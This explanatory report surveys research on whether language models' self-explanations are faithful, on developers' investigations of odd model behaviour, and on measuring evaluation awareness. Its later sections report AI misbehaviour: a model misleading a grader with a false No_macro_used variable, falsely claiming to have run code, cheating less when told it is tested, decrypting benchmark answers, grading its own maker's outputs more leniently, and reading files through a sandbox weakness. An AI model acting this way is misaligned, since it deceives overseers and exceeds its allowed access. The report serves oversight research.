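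The method found few unmentioned biases in Grok 4.1 Fast, largely because the model mentioned demographics so often. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Some of these mentions dismissed the attribute as irrelevant, but the method still tended to count them. Grok's low count therefore doesn't show that its decisions were less biased. Like other automated searches, the method also tests only the attributes that a language model proposes.

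### Two tests of self-explanations

Researchers can treat an explanation as a prediction instead of checking whether it mentions a known cue. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135. A doctor could ask what would have changed the answer, and the model might reply that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. Running the model on the same case with a blood pressure of 110 shows whether the reply was right.

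In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models and three simplified datasets about income, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of values for its two to four features, so the researchers could find the smallest change that would really alter each answer.

When asked only for a change that would alter the answer, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but in 46% of the house price cases it just proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, which reveals almost nothing about how it decides.

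When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed one that was too small. On the income data, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because o3 never made a mistake when asked which of four cases was closest to another. In 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers never found the model trying to predict its own answers, and telling it to do so barely helped.

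*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which shares two authors with the 2025 study, reached a more favourable conclusion with an easier test. A second model, the predictor, saw a question and the first model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in one or two features. It did this with and without the first model's explanation. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the gain is

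(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 30% of the errors (0.09/0.30), so its gain is 30%. The gain was between 11% and 37% across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Still, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, and its explanation was a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men. The pedestrians' sex had affected its choice, but the explanation didn't mention it.

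The two results are compatible because an explanation can identify the right feature without showing where the answer changes. Suppose a model predicts heart disease whenever a patient's blood pressure is above 128. If its explanation cites high blood pressure, an observer can guess that the answer would differ at 110. But an explanation that lowering the pressure from 135 to 130 would change the answer is wrong. The positive result is also an average, and even with the best explanations, almost two thirds of the predictors' errors remained. Newer models may also account for some of the difference between the results.

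*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. This variability explains some, but not all, of the errors in predicting a model's answers from its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

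Self-explanations were less useful for the odd behaviours that CHIVE finds. Karvonen and colleagues gave five predictors explanations from two ordinary Qwen models, and none of the predictors improved. They suggest the type of task may explain the difference. A model that diagnoses heart disease probably uses many of the factors a textbook would list, so a conventional explanation has a good chance of being right. An unusual mistake is more likely to have a cause that a conventional explanation would omit.

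### Privileged access

A self-explanation can help even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations written by other models that had given the same answer provided about 90% of the benefit. The model's own explanations increased the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. That small advantage may come from privileged access, meaning knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer lacks.

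Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a stricter test. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's behaviour, using the same facts about the first. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than the second model does. The questions were simple, such as what the second letter of the first model's answer would be, and the models had to reply without reasoning in writing. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it, so the result wasn't due to one model being better at the task.

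Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to some simple facts about their behaviour. They found no such advantage when models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up like "Are you sure?" would influence their answers. Training did not enable models to predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answer would change if a hint were removed. Qwen was much more accurate than Llama. Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that its answer changed in about half. Trained models were also better than other models at describing their own internal features and predicting the effects of patching their own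 activations.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models to predict the effects of CHIVE's more varied edits. Each model learned from 23,944 examples about itself or about the other model, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

| Study | Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model trained on the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
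| Binder and colleagues | Llama 70B giving in to a user's doubts or suggestions | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B's answer without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of varied edits on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | No advantage | No disadvantage |

Karvonen and colleagues don't know why their result differs from Li's. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear when the questions are so varied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

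*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that when a model predicts itself better than another model does, the advantage could come from differences between the two models rather than introspection. A result from Li and colleagues makes this more plausible, because it suggests that being similar to the model under study may matter more than being the same model. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, while the less similar Qwen3-8B did worse.

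### Training models to predict themselves

Training can make self-reports more accurate even without privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change its behaviour, with answers from CHIVE's experiments. They then tested it on hints, which were not in the training data. Before training, it said that the user's opinion had affected all its verdicts on personal disputes. After training, it said so for 82% of the verdicts that the opinion had changed and 9% of those it hadn't. On multiple-choice questions, it still wrongly reported that the hint had affected its answer in 53% of cases.

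Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well on CHIVE's edits just by reading the transcripts. A developer could therefore ask a strong outside model instead of doing the training. Training Qwen models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which misled strong predictors.

Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model's explanations can follow its new behaviour even when the training examples describe the old one. In a controlled test on Qwen3-8B, this happened only when about 70% or more of the examples matched the model's current behaviour. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither the old behaviour nor the new one.

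### Using self-reports as hypotheses

A self-report can be useful without being reliable, as long as the developer can test it. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan is the applicant's debts, the developer can lower the debts, run the model 30 times and see whether the decision changes. Asking for the reason takes little effort, but the evidence comes from the edit. The developer can also ask another model for possible reasons, since outside models often explain an answer nearly as well as the model that gave it.

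When a model doesn't mention a cue, that is much weaker evidence. Qwen3-8B never suggested that list order had affected its choice of television show, and Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited religion when it changed a loan decision. A developer who tested only the reasons these models gave would have missed both cues. Attributes such as religion, sex and dialect are therefore worth testing in decisions about people, even if they never appear in the reasoning.

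## Developers' investigations of their own models

An outside researcher who notices a model behaving oddly can edit its prompts and, if the weights are public, read its activations. The company that trained the model can also search the training data and look up which answers the training rewarded. Prompt edits can show which cue sets off a behaviour, and the training records may show why the model responds to that cue. Karvonen and colleagues required an explanation to predict what a change to the prompt would do. Their explanations did not cover the training data behind the behaviour.

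In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several investigations of models they had released or were about to release. Some of these traced a behaviour to a fault in training.

### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. No test score had dropped, and the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

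A few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the analysis found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had simply learned a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

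The researchers suspected the training for personalities because the habit seemed to grow with each release. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to the same task, and automatic scores called rewards determine which kinds of answer become more likely. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

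This didn't explain the third of mentions that came from outside Nerdy, so the researchers tracked the habit during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. It grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present. They concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. Reusing the models' own answers as examples in later training could then have reinforced it. When the researchers searched such examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

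OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

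The evidence that the reward caused the goblin mentions is good but incomplete. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks call for more goblins. But answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the reward favored the word itself. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, but OpenAI did not report doing this. The fall in mentions after mid-March doesn't prove that the reward was the cause either, because retiring the personality also removed its instructions from use.

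The investigation began when people noticed a strange word and someone thought it worth counting. It relied on counting words, comparing outputs and searching data. OpenAI's post doesn't describe anyone reading the model's activations. An automated search for odd behaviour might not have helped much with the first step, since CHIVE, for example, skips rare behaviour.

### Claude's answers in Russian

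An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic investigated these conversations during pre-release testing, using an NLA to examine the model's activations.

In one conversation, a user writing in English mentioned vodka, and Claude replied in Russian. The mention of vodka did not seem to cause the switch. The NLA's explanations already referred to Russian before the word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations suggested that Claude had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

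The researchers then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted references to languages in the explanations. References to the language Claude was about to use appeared well before the reply, while those to other foreign languages stayed near zero. Because all five conversations included a switch, the count doesn't show how often the model represents a foreign language but still answers in English.

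From this pattern, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could lower its loss by guessing the original language from clues in the translated prompt, such as unusual phrasing or the mention of a local drink. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

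This would be a shortcut like the water in Waterbirds. Traces of Russian in an English prompt predicted a Russian answer in the faulty examples, but they aren't a good reason to answer an ordinary user in Russian. The investigation identified the likely source of the shortcut more clearly than the cues behind it. Changing "vodka" showed that the word wasn't necessary, but not which parts of the message the model was responding to. Finding the faulty examples is also weaker evidence that they caused the switches than removing them, retraining the model and seeing the switches stop would be.

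The NLA may not have been essential. The strongest evidence came from the search of the training data, and a developer who knew only that the model answered English prompts in Russian might well have thought to search there for mismatched languages. The NLA's explanations did show how early the model represented the user as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that would have revealed this, and they argue that NLAs therefore have an advantage over tools that answer a researcher's specific questions about activations.

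Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the right answer to a maths problem, such as 24, but kept writing a wrong one, such as 48. The researchers called this "answer thrashing". Before they used an NLA to investigate, they suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers.

### Rewards for guessing passwords

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model with two different sets of safeguards, describes another training fault that Anthropic found while developing the model. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) During reinforcement learning, the model practised using a computer in simulated environments. Some of these accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and it then exploited flaws in a related way in environments outside that training.

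Anthropic audited every environment of this kind and removed the faulty ones, but only from future training runs. As with GPT-5.5 and the goblins, the correction came too late for a model already in training. In both cases, a faulty reward in one setting also changed the model's behaviour in others, so a developer who tested only that setting would have underestimated the reward's effect.

### Signs that Claude recognised a test

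A test can contain unintended signs that it is a test. If a model behaves better when it detects them, its test results will be better than its behaviour in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, but Anthropic also wanted to know how often Claude recognised one without mentioning it.

In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether Claude will blackmail the engineer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

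To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random words or word pieces from Claude's side of each conversation and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. A language model, the grader, then judged whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if the grader flagged any of its 50 explanations. It was hard to distinguish explanations that mention a test from those that only describe the format of a question. Two researchers judged 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

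Nobody can observe whether Claude really "believed" that it was in a test, so there is no right answer to compare the measurement with. The researchers instead made three changes that should raise or lower any such belief, and checked whether the measurement moved with it:

| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use tests instead of real conversations | Higher on tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% for Anthropic's own coding conversations |
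| Steer the activations towards or away from "this is a test" | Up or down | Moved as expected on all six tests tried |
| Rewrite the test prompts to sound more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise |

The third change turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

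Anthropic reports that the rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude destroys files or does other damage while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It was below 1% for ordinary claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. On seven of the ten tests where the rate was above 5%, Claude never mentioned a test in writing.

### How much the measurement can show

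The exact percentages depend on an arbitrary rule, which flags a conversation if the grader flags even one of its 50 explanations. This makes the result very sensitive to rare mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, independently of one another, it would flag 39% of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The low rates in real use suggest that the grader makes such mistakes in far fewer than 1% of explanations for ordinary conversations. Mistakes may be more common in tests, whose wording often resembles an exam.

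The comparison with coding conversations is also rough. The grader flagged two of the 50 conversations, and both were about designing tests. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a rate just above 5% doesn't clearly stand out. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified stands out more clearly because it is above that range.

The measurement can miss awareness too. On the blackmail test, Claude mentioned its suspicion in writing more often than the NLA detected it. Those responses were thousands of words long, and the suspicion took up only a small part of them. If the relevant passage makes up 0.5% of a response, 50 random positions will include at least one word from it only 22% of the time. Sampling alone doesn't account for the misses, because the researchers found no mention of the suspicion even in the NLA's explanations for words right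 next to it.

Steering is the weakest of the three checks. The researchers calculated the steering direction by comparing Claude's activations on a prompt that said Claude was being tested with its activations on a similar prompt that didn't. They then added this direction to the activations that the NLA reads. Any tool that can detect the idea of a test should respond to that, so the result confirms that the tool works but doesn't show how often the idea arises without steering.

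An NLA could also identify a benchmark that the model under study has not recognised, because its verbaliser may infer more than the activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a method that reads the whole conversation, because the verbaliser sees only one activation at a time. They also considered asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test, but the question might lead the model to connect clues it hadn't connected before, and a deceptive model could give a false answer. They accept that a probe might work as well as an NLA.

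Together, the checks support using the measurement to compare tests, but not reading 26% as the probability that Claude assigned to being tested, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against. Claude may also recognise SWE-bench Verified without solving its problems any differently. Some explanations mentioned the benchmark's format by name, as one might expect from a model that had read about a popular benchmark during training.

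### Reasoning about hidden graders

During training, a model can also respond to whatever it represents as likely to earn a high score. Anthropic found a possible example in Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in April 2026. The model had to complete a task without using macros, short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway, and its script included a variable named No_macro_used set to "True". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations mentioned a supposed grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, while Claude's written output mentioned neither the grader nor an attempt to mislead it.

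Anyone reading the script could see that the variable was false. The NLA added a possible motive, which nobody can check against the text. The researchers had some support from their experiment with odd and even numbers, where changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed Claude's answers. But that experiment used a toy problem and a different model, so it shows that representations of reward can affect an answer but doesn't show that they explain this script.

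Anthropic has since made such readings a regular part of its tests. For Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic, an agent based on Claude read conversations with the help of an NLA and looked for places where the readings differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well, encouraging the user to turn to friends and a therapist. The NLA's explanations repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, in one place as a "reward-model scoring example", though nothing in the conversation mentioned grading.

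In another conversation, the model wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". This had to be false, because the model had no way of running code. The NLA's explanations also suggested that the model encoded the fact that it had never run the game. If so, the false report was closer to a lie than to a mistake, and a developer might need a different remedy.

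Some explanations described the setting as fake and the request as a test of whether the model would refuse, suggesting that the model had recognised the test. It complied anyway. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

These cases can't show how common any of the patterns are. Most of the conversations came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The company says the patterns resemble those in earlier models and don't indicate significant misalignment.

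### Later Claude models and the effect on behaviour

Evaluation awareness appears to have increased in newer Claude models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The card describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

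The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reads each conversation from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readings connect the recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made. As cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share of conversations with such a score was:

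| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 16% and 26%, which came from a different method and didn't require a connection to the model's choices. In principle the new measure is more useful, because it tries to separate information that a model uses from information that it merely encodes. But it relies on a judge's opinion, rather than an experiment, to connect a reading to a choice. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether, or how much, to discount the audit's other results.

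Editing a prompt can show what a model responds to. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that gives an AI agent a tempting opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

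This is direct evidence that a cue about testing can change what the newer model does, but the work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. It covered one task and used the edit that had looked most informative in earlier work. The added sentence might also work as a hint to behave well, regardless of what the model represents about being tested. Even if the model responds to an explicit statement, that doesn't show how often it recognises a test without such a cue.

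Other results from the same investigation fit the idea that Fable 5.2 recognises such traps. Across peralice's whole set of tempting tasks, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a task from an established coding benchmark that happened to have a scoring flaw. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also gave false descriptions of its own solutions, which were so convincing that peralice at first thought the automatic grader might be flagging honest work by mistake.

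In an earlier case, the effect was visible without any special tool. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports runs in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. This awareness would have inflated the model's measured ability, whereas the usual worry in safety tests is that awareness makes a model look better behaved.

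### What the companies choose to publish

Developers decide which of these investigations to publish, and they have a commercial interest in how their models appear. OpenAI's post describes a mystery the company solved, and the case studies from Anthropic's NLA team are ones where the tool suggested something useful. Neither can be used to estimate how often a company fails to find the cause of a strange behaviour it investigates. A harmless obsession with goblins is also easier to admit than many other faults. But Anthropic has published results that reflect badly on its models, including a finding that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

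Anthropic checked its choice of what to report by giving a draft of the safety findings for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, and asking whether the draft was fair. The model also had access to many of the company's internal discussions. The review, which Anthropic published, called the draft accurate but criticized some omissions, including details of two observations from outside testers and some known gaps in the audit. The company replied that it needed the testers' permission to describe the observations, and that it considered both less serious than an incident it did report. Claude Mythos 5 isn't an independent reviewer, but it had access to internal discussions that probably no outside reviewer has seen.

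Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught that incident and some more serious ones in cybersecurity tests. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a weakness in the sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, partly because the model didn't try to hide what it was doing.

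Rare behaviours are especially hard to detect. Anthropic's automated audit consists of about 720 investigations per model. If a behaviour appeared in one investigation in 5,000, the audit would miss it about 87% of the time. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any practical number of tests to describe well.

Outsiders with access to a company's model can repeat some of the company's experiments on it. For example, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade records of bad behaviour by AI models, and changed only whether the prompt said that Claude or another company's model had produced them. The model responded to the supposed author, grading about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when it was Claude.

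Outsiders could not have done the same for the goblins or the answers in Russian. ChatGPT's users noticed the goblins and could have measured the Nerdy personality's effect by switching it on and off. But only the companies had the records needed to find the reward that favoured goblins, or the prompts that someone had translated without their answers. Outsiders would need those records to check whether the companies had found the right cause.
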